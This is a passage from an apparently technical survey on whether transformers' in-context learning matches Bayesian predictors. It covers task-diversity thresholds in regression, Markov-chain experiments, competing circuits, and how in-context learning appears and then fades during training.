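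For sense (a), the model may use any prior, so forecasts that look wrong can still be Bayesian. Suppose a model forecasts heads at 0.05 after 25 heads in 100 flips and at 0.95 after 75. These forecasts look grossly overconfident, but a Bayesian who was certain that every coin lands heads either 5% or 95% of the time would make the same ones. The experimenter can test this explanation with a fair coin. With this prior, the forecast would be about 0.95 after 51 heads in 100 flips and about 0.05 after 49. A model whose forecasts don't jump like that must be using some other prior or weighing the evidence wrongly.

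Other comparisons give the same result for every prior over a coin's fixed bias. Under any such prior, a Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on the order of the flips or on how many appear in each message. The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues fitted makes order matter, so it is inconsistent with all of these priors. An experimenter can also state the prior, as Filbry and colleagues did, or look only at changes in log odds, which don't depend on the prior.

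An empty prompt gives a model's starting forecast but not the strength of its prior. A forecast of 0.7 could come from a prior with the weight of ten imaginary coin flips or a thousand. The first few updates can distinguish these cases only if one already assumes that the model weighs evidence correctly.

Even where the prior drops out, the comparison still depends on the likelihood, which is the model's assumption about how the hidden fact produces the evidence. Sobotka and colleagues told the models in their standard prompt for the repeated games that players may adapt their strategies over time, but the opponents' strategies were fixed. If players drift away from their initial strategies, later moves carry less information about an opponent's original type, so a model that relied on the prompt would be right to update less as the game went on.

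## The number of training tasks at which transformers depart from the Bayesian optimum

An experimenter who trains a small transformer from scratch chooses the latent tasks and how often each one appears. These choices fix the prior, so the experimenter can test sense (b), optimality for the actual training distribution.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study the effect of the number of training tasks. Transformers trained on a few dozen tasks came very close to the Bayesian optimum for those tasks, but transformers trained on tens of thousands did not. Their loss on the training tasks was higher than the optimum, though they did well on tasks that had never occurred in training.

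### Two priors for the same data

The latent task in these experiments is a vector **w** of eight numbers. Each example in the prompt is a pair. The input **x** consists of eight random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the target is

$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise ε has variance 0.25. A prompt holds up to 16 pairs that share the same **w**, and the transformer predicts each target from its input and the pairs before it.

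Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* task vectors from a standard normal distribution and fixed them. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked with equal probability, with fresh inputs and noise. They varied *M*, the task diversity, up to 2²⁰ (about a million). The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Each task appeared in about two million of those sequences when *M* was 64, and in about 3,900 when *M* was 2¹⁵ (32,768).

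Training minimized squared error instead of log loss. The best prediction under squared error is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, so this design tests whether a network's point forecasts are right, but not whether its predictions carry the right amount of uncertainty.

The optimum for the training data is the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the *M* training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its estimate of the task before the *k*-th prediction is a weighted average of the training vectors:

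$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x}_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - \mathbf{w}_l^\top \mathbf{x}_j)^2\big)}\;\mathbf{w}_i.$$

The better a training task fits the examples so far, the more weight it gets.

The generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole normal distribution from which the training tasks came. Its estimate is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while pulling the estimate toward zero:

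$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k = (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

The rows of **X** are the inputs so far, **y** lists their targets, and σ² is the noise variance. No training task appears in this formula.

A case with one dimension and two training tasks, *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, shows how far apart the two predictors can be. Suppose the prompt comes from a new task, *w* = 0.2, and the first example is *y* = 0.2 at *x* = 1. The task *w* = 1 misses the target by 0.8 and the task *w* = −1 misses it by 1.2. The odds in favor of *w* = 1 are therefore

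$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1.2^2 - 0.8^2}{2 \times 0.25}\right) = e^{1.6} \approx 5,$$

and the memorizing predictor's estimate is 0.832 × 1 + 0.168 × (−1), or about 0.66. Ridge regression gives 0.2/(1 + 0.25) = 0.16. The table extends the comparison to ten identical examples, and to a prompt that comes from one of the training tasks.

| True task | Examples (all at *x* = 1) | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
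|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (new) | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (new) | One, *y* = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 (new) | Ten, *y* = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.195 |
| 1 (in training) | One, *y* = 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | Ten, *y* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.976 |

After ten examples from the new task, the odds for *w* = 1 are almost nine million to one, so the memorizing predictor puts almost all its probability on a wrong task. The examples increased the error of its estimate from 0.2 to 0.8. The predictor applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior gives *w* = 0.2 a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

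The memorizing predictor is far better on the training task, since it reaches 0.999 after a single example. A network that trains only on *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 therefore has a higher training loss if it behaves like ridge regression than if it behaves like the memorizing predictor.

### Where more data changes its effect

With up to about 2⁶ training tasks, the transformers' error on those tasks closely matched that of the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest error possible. On new tasks, they did much worse than ridge regression. These results are good evidence for sense (b) at low task diversity, including the poor performance it implies on new tasks.

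Above 2⁶ tasks, the networks began to depart from the memorizing predictor. They did better than it on new tasks and worse on the training tasks. Too little training could explain this, because a network trains on fewer sequences from each task when there are more tasks. If so, more data should bring the network back to the memorizing predictor.

Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of training sequences while keeping the same tasks. Between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the networks' predictions away from ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ tasks on, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on both new tasks and training tasks. The effect reversed at the same point when the networks were trained for twice as many steps instead of with larger batches. The task-diversity threshold of this network therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

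At the threshold, the training tasks don't yet fill the space densely enough for the memorizing predictor and ridge regression to agree, so we can still tell which one the transformer matches. With 2¹⁵ training tasks in eight dimensions, the one closest to a typical new task is still about 0.9 away, and a typical task vector has a length of only 2.8. The memorizing predictor is still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, while the transformer is about as good as ridge regression.

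Above the threshold, the network's training loss is higher than that of another predictor, whose formula Raventós and colleagues know. Yet when they gave the network more data from the same tasks, it moved further toward ridge regression. Strictly speaking, this violates sense (b), because the training sequences came from *M* tasks and the network does not predict as if only those tasks existed. It does match the Bayesian predictor for a different prior, so whether to call it "non-Bayesian" is disputed.

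These results don't show whether the network was unable to represent the optimal predictor or training failed to find it. At the threshold, the 32,768 training tasks amount to about 262,000 numbers, and the network has roughly 1.6 million weights, so it probably had room to store them. Weighing a prompt against all the stored tasks in one pass through eight layers may have been harder than storing them.

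Raventós and colleagues looked for signs of undertraining in a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training on eight times as much data did not move the threshold. Below it, networks often approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away again. They also averaged the weights of a network trained on *M* tasks with those of a network that got a new task in every sequence, and measured the training loss of the result. For small *M*, the averaged network had a much higher loss than either original. From about 2¹³ tasks on, its loss was hardly higher, which suggests that training on many tasks and training on unlimited tasks lead to the same kind of solution. These runs were finite, however, and later work disputes whether the threshold is permanent.

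### Is the network a blurred memorizer?

A simpler explanation is that the network stores each training task's vector with some error. Its effective prior would then be spread around the training tasks instead of concentrated exactly on them, so the network could learn new tasks.

The two-task example shows that this is a serious alternative, because slightly blurring the training tasks removes most of the memorizing predictor's error on new ones. When normal distributions of variance 0.25 replace the points at 1 and −1, the estimate after ten examples of *y* = 0.2 falls from 1.00 to about 0.24, close to ridge regression's 0.195.

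Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation with a smoothed memorizing predictor, which places a normal distribution around every training task. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than this predictor on new tasks. Smoothing by the same width in every direction therefore can't account for the networks' performance. The comparison doesn't rule out more complex kinds of imprecision, such as a different error for each task.

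Another test followed the networks along paths between pairs of training tasks. The vector halfway between two tasks, stretched to their average length, is far from anything in the training data. The networks' errors there, averaged over many pairs, depended on the number of training tasks:

- With 2⁵ tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor along the whole path and did badly in the middle.
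- With 2¹⁰ tasks, it beat the memorizing predictor in the middle but was not yet as good as ridge regression.
- With 2¹⁵ tasks, it was as good as ridge regression even in the middle.

All of these comparisons use point forecasts, and two different posteriors can have the same mean. Aswadi and colleagues therefore extended their rollout method from coins to regression. They trained transformers to output a full distribution over targets, then ran an ordinary regression on each completed rollout to get one sample from the implied posterior. With 8 training tasks and a prompt from one of them, the samples closely matched the memorizing predictor's posterior. As the number of tasks grew, the samples moved toward the generalizing predictor's posterior.

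Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift from one prior to the other with Markov chains and with sequences of balls drawn from urns. In the urn experiment, on prompts of 16 balls, the shift was visible in the distance between posteriors but not in the distance between predictions, so a researcher who looks only at predictions can miss it.

Aswadi and colleagues found that, on prompts from a new regression task, the posterior implied by the network trained on 8 tasks matched neither the memorizing predictor's nor the generalizing predictor's. They say they can't tell whether the network departs from both predictors on unfamiliar prompts or its rollouts there are too far from exchangeable for the method to work. Agreement with the memorizing predictor on training tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a network does on a prompt unlike its training data.

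### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the network and its training as well as on the tasks. Raventós and colleagues varied several of these factors.

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| More dimensions: 8, 16, 32 | Rises: roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵, 2¹⁶ tasks |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | Falls, but predictions above the threshold are less accurate |
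| More layers or wider layers in the small network | Rises |
| Wider layers in the main network | No visible change |
| Task vectors from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one | Still between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks |

The dimension experiment used a larger network, longer prompts, and enough extra noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold roughly doubled when the dimension doubled. The number of points needed to cover the space of tasks at a given spacing grows exponentially with dimension, so coverage cannot explain such a slow rise. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the distance between the transformer and ridge regression hardly depended on the dimension, while the memorizing predictor fell further behind as the dimension rose. The experiment tested only three dimensions, which is little evidence for a general law but enough to rule out exponential growth over this range.

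Ridge regression is not optimal under a Laplace prior, so the Laplace result helps show whether networks adapt to the prior or use ridge regression regardless, as they might because it is simple. Raventós and colleagues approximated the optimum with a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, and networks above the threshold approached this approximation as they got more data. This suggests that the networks learned something about the distribution behind their finite list of tasks.

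The number of weights can't fully explain a network's threshold, because making the main network wider adds weights without moving its threshold. By the usual count for this architecture, the main network has about eight times as many weights as the small one, and its threshold is also about eight times higher. That comparison alone might suggest that a network generalizes when it runs out of capacity to store its training tasks.

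Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition of this kind mathematically. They simplified attention until training became a regression problem with an exact solution. They then let the dimension *d* go to infinity, with the prompt length and the number of tasks growing in proportion to *d* and the number of training sequences in proportion to *d*². In this limit, the model shifts from memorizing its training tasks to learning new ones as the ratio of tasks to dimensions rises, which agrees with the roughly linear growth that Raventós and colleagues measured.

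The agreement is less informative than it looks, because this simplified model cannot represent the memorizing predictor exactly. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, make this point and analyze a setting without that limitation. Each training document consists of words drawn independently from one of *M* topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for a vocabulary of *V* words. The generalizing predictor only has to count words. After *t* words, it gives word *a* the probability

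$$\frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{t + V},$$

which extends the coin forecast (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to more than two outcomes.

Cagnetta and Christensen explain the threshold by how many numbers a network has to learn. The memorizing predictor needs the word probabilities of every topic, which is *M*(*V* − 1) numbers. The generalizing predictor needs only a linear map from word counts to predictions, which has *V*² entries however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, the memorizing predictor needs 15,872 numbers and the generalizing one 1,024. In standard statistical theory, the excess loss from estimating *p* numbers is about *p* divided by twice the number of training words. The generalizing predictor therefore becomes worth using first if *M* is much larger than *V*/(2*G*), where *G* is the amount by which it beats a uniform guess, in nats per word. One-layer transformers followed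 the predicted scales, with no parameters fitted. However, the threshold determines only which predictor appears first. In their theory, the network ends up with the memorizing predictor at any number of topics, unless something limits the network or its training.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, replaced the regression tasks with Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random chains with ten states each, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from these chains. Like the regression experiments, this tests sense (b).

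The networks' predictions resembled four algorithms, which differ in two ways. Each algorithm either retrieves one of the training chains or estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone. Each also uses either only the frequency of each state (unigrams) or the frequency of each transition from one state to the next (bigrams).

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One switches state 90% of the time and the other repeats its state 90% of the time. The prompt is ABABABA. The algorithms then give these probabilities that the next state is B:

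| Algorithm | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | 3 of the 7 states are B | 0.43 |
| Bigram estimation | A led to B 3 times out of 3, with one imaginary count for each outcome: 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so they stay equally likely | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | Six switches in a row favor the switching chain by 9⁶ to 1 | 0.90 |

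Bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor, and bigram estimation is the generalizing one. Park and colleagues note that both are Bayesian, under different priors. The unigram versions ignore the order of the states, so neither is optimal for data like these.

To tell which algorithm a network resembled, they shuffled the states in the prompt, which should change the predictions only if the network uses bigrams. They also checked whether its predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of unseen chains, which would indicate retrieval.

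Measured after 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains grew to 2⁶, then dropped abruptly. Above 2⁶ chains, the error was almost the same on new chains as on training chains. The 2⁶ threshold comes from a single point in training, so it isn't comparable with the threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks in the regression experiments, which marks where the effect of more data reverses.

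Networks between these regimes seemed to mix the four algorithms. Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the algorithms' predictions. They chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, yet the same weights predicted how the network would do on new chains. This supports sense (c).

The size of the network and the complexity of the data also mattered. When Park and colleagues made the network four times wider, bigram estimation took 2¹⁰ chains to appear instead of 2⁶. They suggest that a wider network learns the retrieval algorithms faster, which leaves bigram estimation less chance to form. With two states instead of ten, bigram estimation almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. This last result is hard to interpret because a two-state chain has only two free probabilities, and 2,048 chains cover the possibilities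 so densely that retrieval and estimation give nearly the same forecasts.

### A race and a limit on storage

The most detailed account of why thresholds exist also comes from the Markov setting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced which parts of a two-layer network carry out each algorithm and found two thresholds with different causes.

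At about 94 chains, the cause is a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the outputs of two circuits,

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises circuit *a*'s share ϑ whenever *a* gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit *b* does. Training also adjusts a circuit more strongly when its share is larger, so the circuit with the larger share learns faster and the other stalls. The generalizing circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. With enough chains, the generalizing circuit forms first and can prevail even if the memorizing circuit would have reached a lower loss.

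Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned to generalize or memorize. When they slowed only the learning of the generalizing circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing the learning of one circuit doesn't change how much the network can store, so limited capacity can't explain the doubling.

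They also trained 64 networks with 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed the generalizing circuit early, while others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. So near this threshold, the training distribution alone is not enough to predict which prior a network's forecasts will reflect.

A second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, seems to come from the network's limited capacity. Above it, the network should be unable to memorize its chains however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues did not observe this threshold directly but extrapolated it from how long networks took to memorize fewer chains. A separate extrapolation, from the fraction of chains that networks had memorized, gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, capacity was limited more by converting a recognized chain into its transition probabilities than by recognizing it. Removing one layer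 from the part that does this conversion reduced the limit by a factor of ten.

The limit near 7,000 chains resembles the threshold of Raventós and colleagues more than the race at 94 chains does, because the limit and the threshold both concern what happens as training data keeps increasing. The race determines only whether a generalizing circuit forms.

The circuit tracing also strengthens the case for sense (b) at low task diversity. The memorizing circuit averages information about all neighboring pairs of states into a single vector. Gibson and colleagues took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. Simple linear decoders suggested that the vector represents the posterior over the training chains rather than the transition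 frequencies. So the network's forecasts match the Bayesian ones, and it computes them using something like a posterior.

### Diversity beyond the number of tasks

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the shift from the memorizing to the generalizing predictor in regression, urn and classification tasks. In all of these experiments, diversity is the number of training tasks, and new test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Other researchers have varied the range of the tasks as well as their number.

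*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats the number of training tasks and the range of directions they cover as separate kinds of diversity. Networks trained on few tasks did badly on all new tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow range learned new tasks inside that range but failed outside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide range also succeeded outside it. Networks began to succeed outside the range when it reached an angle of about 120°, regardless of the number of dimensions or layers. The threshold in the number of tasks, however, rises with dimension.

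A network that does well on tasks outside the training range matches neither the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks nor the one whose prior covers the whole region they came from. If a prior allows only values between 0 and 1, the Bayesian estimate can never be −0.5, whatever the evidence. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes another definition of diversity, based on low-dimensional subspaces, and also shows that diverse training can produce generalization to tasks with zero probability density in training.

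How much adding tasks worsens predictions on the training tasks also depends on how the network learns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies targets that are a nonlinear function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. It compares a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, with a feature learner, which adapts its features to the data. The total number of training prompts stayed at 1.2 million while the number of tasks rose from 24 to 192, so each task got fewer prompts. For both learners, more tasks narrowed the gap between performance on new tasks and on training tasks. The kernel learner improved on new tasks but got worse on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks.

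### What counts as a task in natural language

No one has measured a task-diversity threshold for a language model trained on ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to sort a language corpus into tasks and measure their diversity. A biography of Marie Curie could count as an instance of biography, of writing about physics, of English prose from a certain decade or of one author's style. The number of tasks in a corpus depends on which of these distinctions one draws.

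The definition of the threshold is also hard to apply to models trained on internet text. It requires adding training data while keeping the set of tasks fixed, but more internet text usually brings new subjects, authors and formats. The definition also refers to the generalizing predictor, and writing that down requires knowing the distribution from which the tasks came. The experimenters chose a normal distribution for the regression tasks, but nobody knows the corresponding distribution for authors or characters.

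Raventós and colleagues cautiously suggest that a moderate threshold in regression may mean that language models can handle many tasks quite unlike the text they trained on. They also found that below the threshold, more data without more tasks made the networks worse at new tasks, so a large corpus does not guarantee good in-context learning.

The closest thing to a count comes from instruction training, where a researcher can at least number the instructions. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained models on string rewriting, in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one piece of text with another. Models began to follow rules they had never seen once the set of training rules was diverse enough, even with very few examples of each rule. Related experiments put numbers on this:

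- *Only-IF* (2024) kept the total at one million training examples and varied how many rules they were spread over. Models generalized well to unseen rules with more than 1,000 training rules. In a variant that included many inputs to which the rule did not apply, about 400 were enough.
- *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that models needed at least 500 rules. Variety in the inputs mattered too. Models did worse if the text to be replaced had always occurred the same number of times in their training examples.

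These figures come from one artificial task, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for instructions in English. The experiments also provide little evidence about Bayesian inference, because the prompt states the rule, so the model has no latent task to infer from examples, and none of them compares the model with a memorizing or a generalizing predictor. They show that the number of distinct tasks can matter more than the number of examples per task, which is compatible with many explanations of how a model generalizes.

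## In-context learning that appears and then disappears during training

A transformer's predictions can come close to those of one Bayesian predictor early in training and a different one later, even though the training data come from the same source throughout. Researchers call this transience and have found two forms of it. In classification, networks learn to read answers from the prompt and later stop doing so. In regression, networks first approach the generalizing predictor, then move toward the memorizing one.

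The classification experiments contrast in-context learning with in-weights learning, which is recalling answers stored in the weights during training. A model uses its weights to complete "The capital of France is", but if the prompt names the capital of an invented country, the model has to get the answer from the prompt. The memorizing predictor in regression combines the two, storing the training tasks in the weights and using the prompt to identify which one applies.

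### Labels that a network can look up or remember

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labeled images followed by a query image, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query. The dataset had 1,600 characters with 20 images each, and each character kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore find the answer by matching the query to one of the labeled images or by remembering the character's label.

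Suppose that character X always had the label 23 in training and character Y the label 24. Three kinds of test prompt, each with X as the query, separate the strategies:

| Test | What the prompt contains | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X labeled 0, Y labeled 1 | 0 | No help in choosing between 0 and 1 |
| In-weights | Other characters with their usual labels | None | 23 |
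| Swapped labels | X labeled 24, Y labeled 23 | 24 | 23 |

An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, while accuracy on the in-context test was still rising. Singh and colleagues trained a network for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose and the training loss kept falling. Training covered at most 1.6 billion of the more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so the network was not simply memorizing whole sequences.

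Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Wider networks reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. Adding more characters also helped, more than adding images of each character did. A moderately skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed both the peak and the decline. With a much stronger skew, the network never learned to use the prompt.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strengths, in-context learning lasted until the end of the experiment, and in-weights learning faded instead. A stronger penalty made in-context learning transient again. Penalizing only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers also helped, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. Earlier research had located stored facts in the feed-forward layers. Singh and colleagues take these results as evidence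 that the two strategies compete inside the network.

This form of transience provides little evidence about sense (b), optimality for the training distribution. Prompts with swapped labels never occur in training, so a predictor can be optimal for the training data and give either answer to them. The training loss was falling, so the network was getting closer to the optimum as it stopped using the prompt. The experiment shows that good predictions on the training distribution don't determine how a network will weigh its prompt against its memory when the two conflict.

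### From the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one

In regression, the change is a move toward sense (b), because the memorizing predictor is the optimum for the training tasks. Below the task-diversity threshold, the small network that Raventós and colleagues trained first approached ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, and then moved away. With *M* training tasks, it came closest at a training step

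$$t^* \propto M^{0.47}.$$

Doubling the number of tasks delayed the turning point by a factor of only about 1.4. Doubling also halves each task's share of the training data, so the network had trained on about 30% fewer sequences per task when its predictions began to move away from ridge regression.

The rule held up to 2¹⁰ tasks. With more tasks, the network was still getting closer to ridge regression after two million steps, long after the turning point the rule predicted. Raventós and colleagues interpret the rule's failure above 2¹⁰ tasks as a real difference in how the networks learn, not just a sign of too little training. They acknowledge that the learning rate shrank toward the end of training, which slows any late change.

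Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed the same change in two-layer transformers. With very few tasks, the networks went straight to the memorizing predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, they came close to ridge regression first, and with 362 or more they stayed there. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. Let *u* be a simple solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ, and *v* a more complex solution with lower loss. After *n* examples, the log odds in favor of the simple one are roughly

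$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx -(\ell_u - \ell_v)\,n + (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n.$$

The penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to *n*, while the advantage of simplicity grows only in proportion to log *n*, so the complex solution eventually replaces the simple one. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, the switch comes after about 55,000 examples. More training tasks bring the two predictors' losses closer together and make memorization more complex, which delays the switch. With a loss gap of 0.005 and a complexity gap of 100, it comes after about 248,000 examples.

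The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, is a kind of effective parameter count. Carroll and colleagues estimated it from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. As the theory requires, the estimate for memorizing networks grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where transience began. But the estimate leveled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks had memorized their tasks only approximately.

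The theory also implies that the network should always eventually stop using ridge regression, but above the threshold it didn't. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. Their formula describes an ideal learner's beliefs about which weights to use, so even a perfect fit would not show that the network's predictions are Bayesian in any of the three senses. Wurgaft and colleagues use a similar trade-off to predict when the switch happens.

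*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that the generalizing predictor is approximately an underfitted version of the memorizing one, so the early closeness to ridge regression may not be a separate solution. The two-task example, with *w* = 1 and *w* = −1 and a noise variance of 0.25, shows why. After one example at *x* = 1, the memorizing predictor's estimate is a curved function of *y*, and for *y* = 0.2 it was 0.66. If the network can only fit a straight line, the line with the lowest training loss depends on the tasks only through their mean and variance, which are 0 and 1. Its slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the estimate is 0.16, the same as ridge regression gives. A network that has learned only this linear part will therefore look as if its prior covered every possible task, although it has seen only two.

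Turnbull and Simon worked out the theory for kernel regression, a method whose features stay fixed during training. It first learns the average task, then something close to ridge regression, and then the ways in which the set of training tasks deviates from a normal distribution. Learning these deviations moves it toward memorization. If transformers learn similarly, removing the deviations should delay memorization even when the number of tasks stays the same.

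To test this, they trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and adjusted the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary random tasks, the network approached ridge regression and then memorized the tasks. With 30% of the usual excess kurtosis, it memorized them later, and with no excess kurtosis, it stayed close to ridge regression for the whole run. Every run used 256 tasks, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference. On this account, task diversity matters largely because a bigger random sample of tasks looks more like the normal distribution it came from. The theory covers only linear regression, and it still predicts memorization after enough training.

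### A race between two learning speeds

Unlike these two accounts, the theory in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) depends on what each part of the network does. The network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, and it learns random yes-or-no labels for *K* items. Each prompt contains *N* labeled items, one of which is an exact copy of the query. In the theory, the attention layer copies the label from the prompt, the feed-forward network memorizes labels, and their contributions to the log odds add. Each part slows the other's learning only by leaving it fewer errors to learn from.

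Whether in-context learning appears then depends on a race, much like the one that Gibson and colleagues found with Markov chains. The time it takes to form grows in proportion to *N*. In separate experiments, the time needed to memorize the items grew like $K^{0.7}$. In-context learning should therefore win once *K* exceeds a threshold proportional to

$$N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

The measured exponent was 1.41. The theory also predicts that runs near the threshold will either learn to use the prompt fairly early or never learn to. About 250 runs with different random seeds showed this split, with few cases in between.

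Transience needs one more ingredient, a penalty on the attention layer's contribution *w* to the log odds of the correct label. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

$$c\,e^{-w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2,$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *c* starts near 1 and shrinks as the feed-forward network memorizes. The best *w* satisfies $w e^{w} = c/\lambda$. With λ = 0.001 and no memorization, *w* is 5.25, so the prompt alone gives the correct label odds of about 190 to 1. When memory has reduced *c* to 0.001, the best *w* is 0.57, or odds of less than 2 to 1. Copying from the prompt is then hardly worth its penalty, and the network gradually stops doing it.

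In runs where in-context learning faded, the errors on prompts that required copying and on prompts that required memory were related as the theory predicts. But it faded only when Nguyen and Reddy penalized the attention layer's weights more heavily than the feed-forward network's. In the 2023 image experiments, in-context learning faded without any penalty on the weights, so this mechanism cannot be the whole explanation.

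### Strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a smaller version of the image network, with two attention layers and prompts of only two labeled images. They found that in the strategy that replaces in-context learning, the network uses its memory to choose among the labels in the prompt, rather than relying on recall alone. At the end of training, the network picked the correct label with 98.7% accuracy when that label appeared anywhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When the label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

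This hybrid and in-context learning share the network's second layer. Singh and colleagues showed this by inserting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the same network. Versions from after the initial phase of training still used the prompt almost exactly as before. The two strategies differ in the first layer, which connects each label to the image before it during in-context learning and later stops doing so.

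If the strategies share a layer, progress on one should help the other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network learned very slowly from scratch, but quickly when given the finished second layer from the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of the run's earlier in-context phase, so a further experiment used second layers from a run that had rewarded only the hybrid strategy. Layers from the middle of that run helped, while very early and very late ones did not. So the slowly developing hybrid makes in-context learning possible for a while and later displaces it.

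Competition should favor in-context learning if it is learned faster and ends up just as accurate. In the original task it is slightly less accurate, possibly because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either.

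This result may also reconcile the two accounts. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts always contained an exact copy of the query, so training did not push their network away from copying until a penalty discouraged it. But neither account covers every case. Wurgaft and colleagues found transience in a one-layer transformer that predicts draws from urns and never forms induction heads, the attention circuits that usually do the copying.

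### Evidence from large language models

In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented transience in large language models. They suggested that the variety of text and its many rare words might delay it. Later evidence suggests that models lose particular abilities during training, rather than in-context learning in general.

The clearest example is the loss of the ability to infer an unfamiliar word's part of speech from context. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied training checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, models that learn to fill in missing words. They used sentences of the form "The dog is happy" but replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so only their positions in the sentence revealed their parts of speech. A simple classifier using the models' activations identified the part of speech well early in training, but its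 accuracy fell to chance by the end. Anand and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token.

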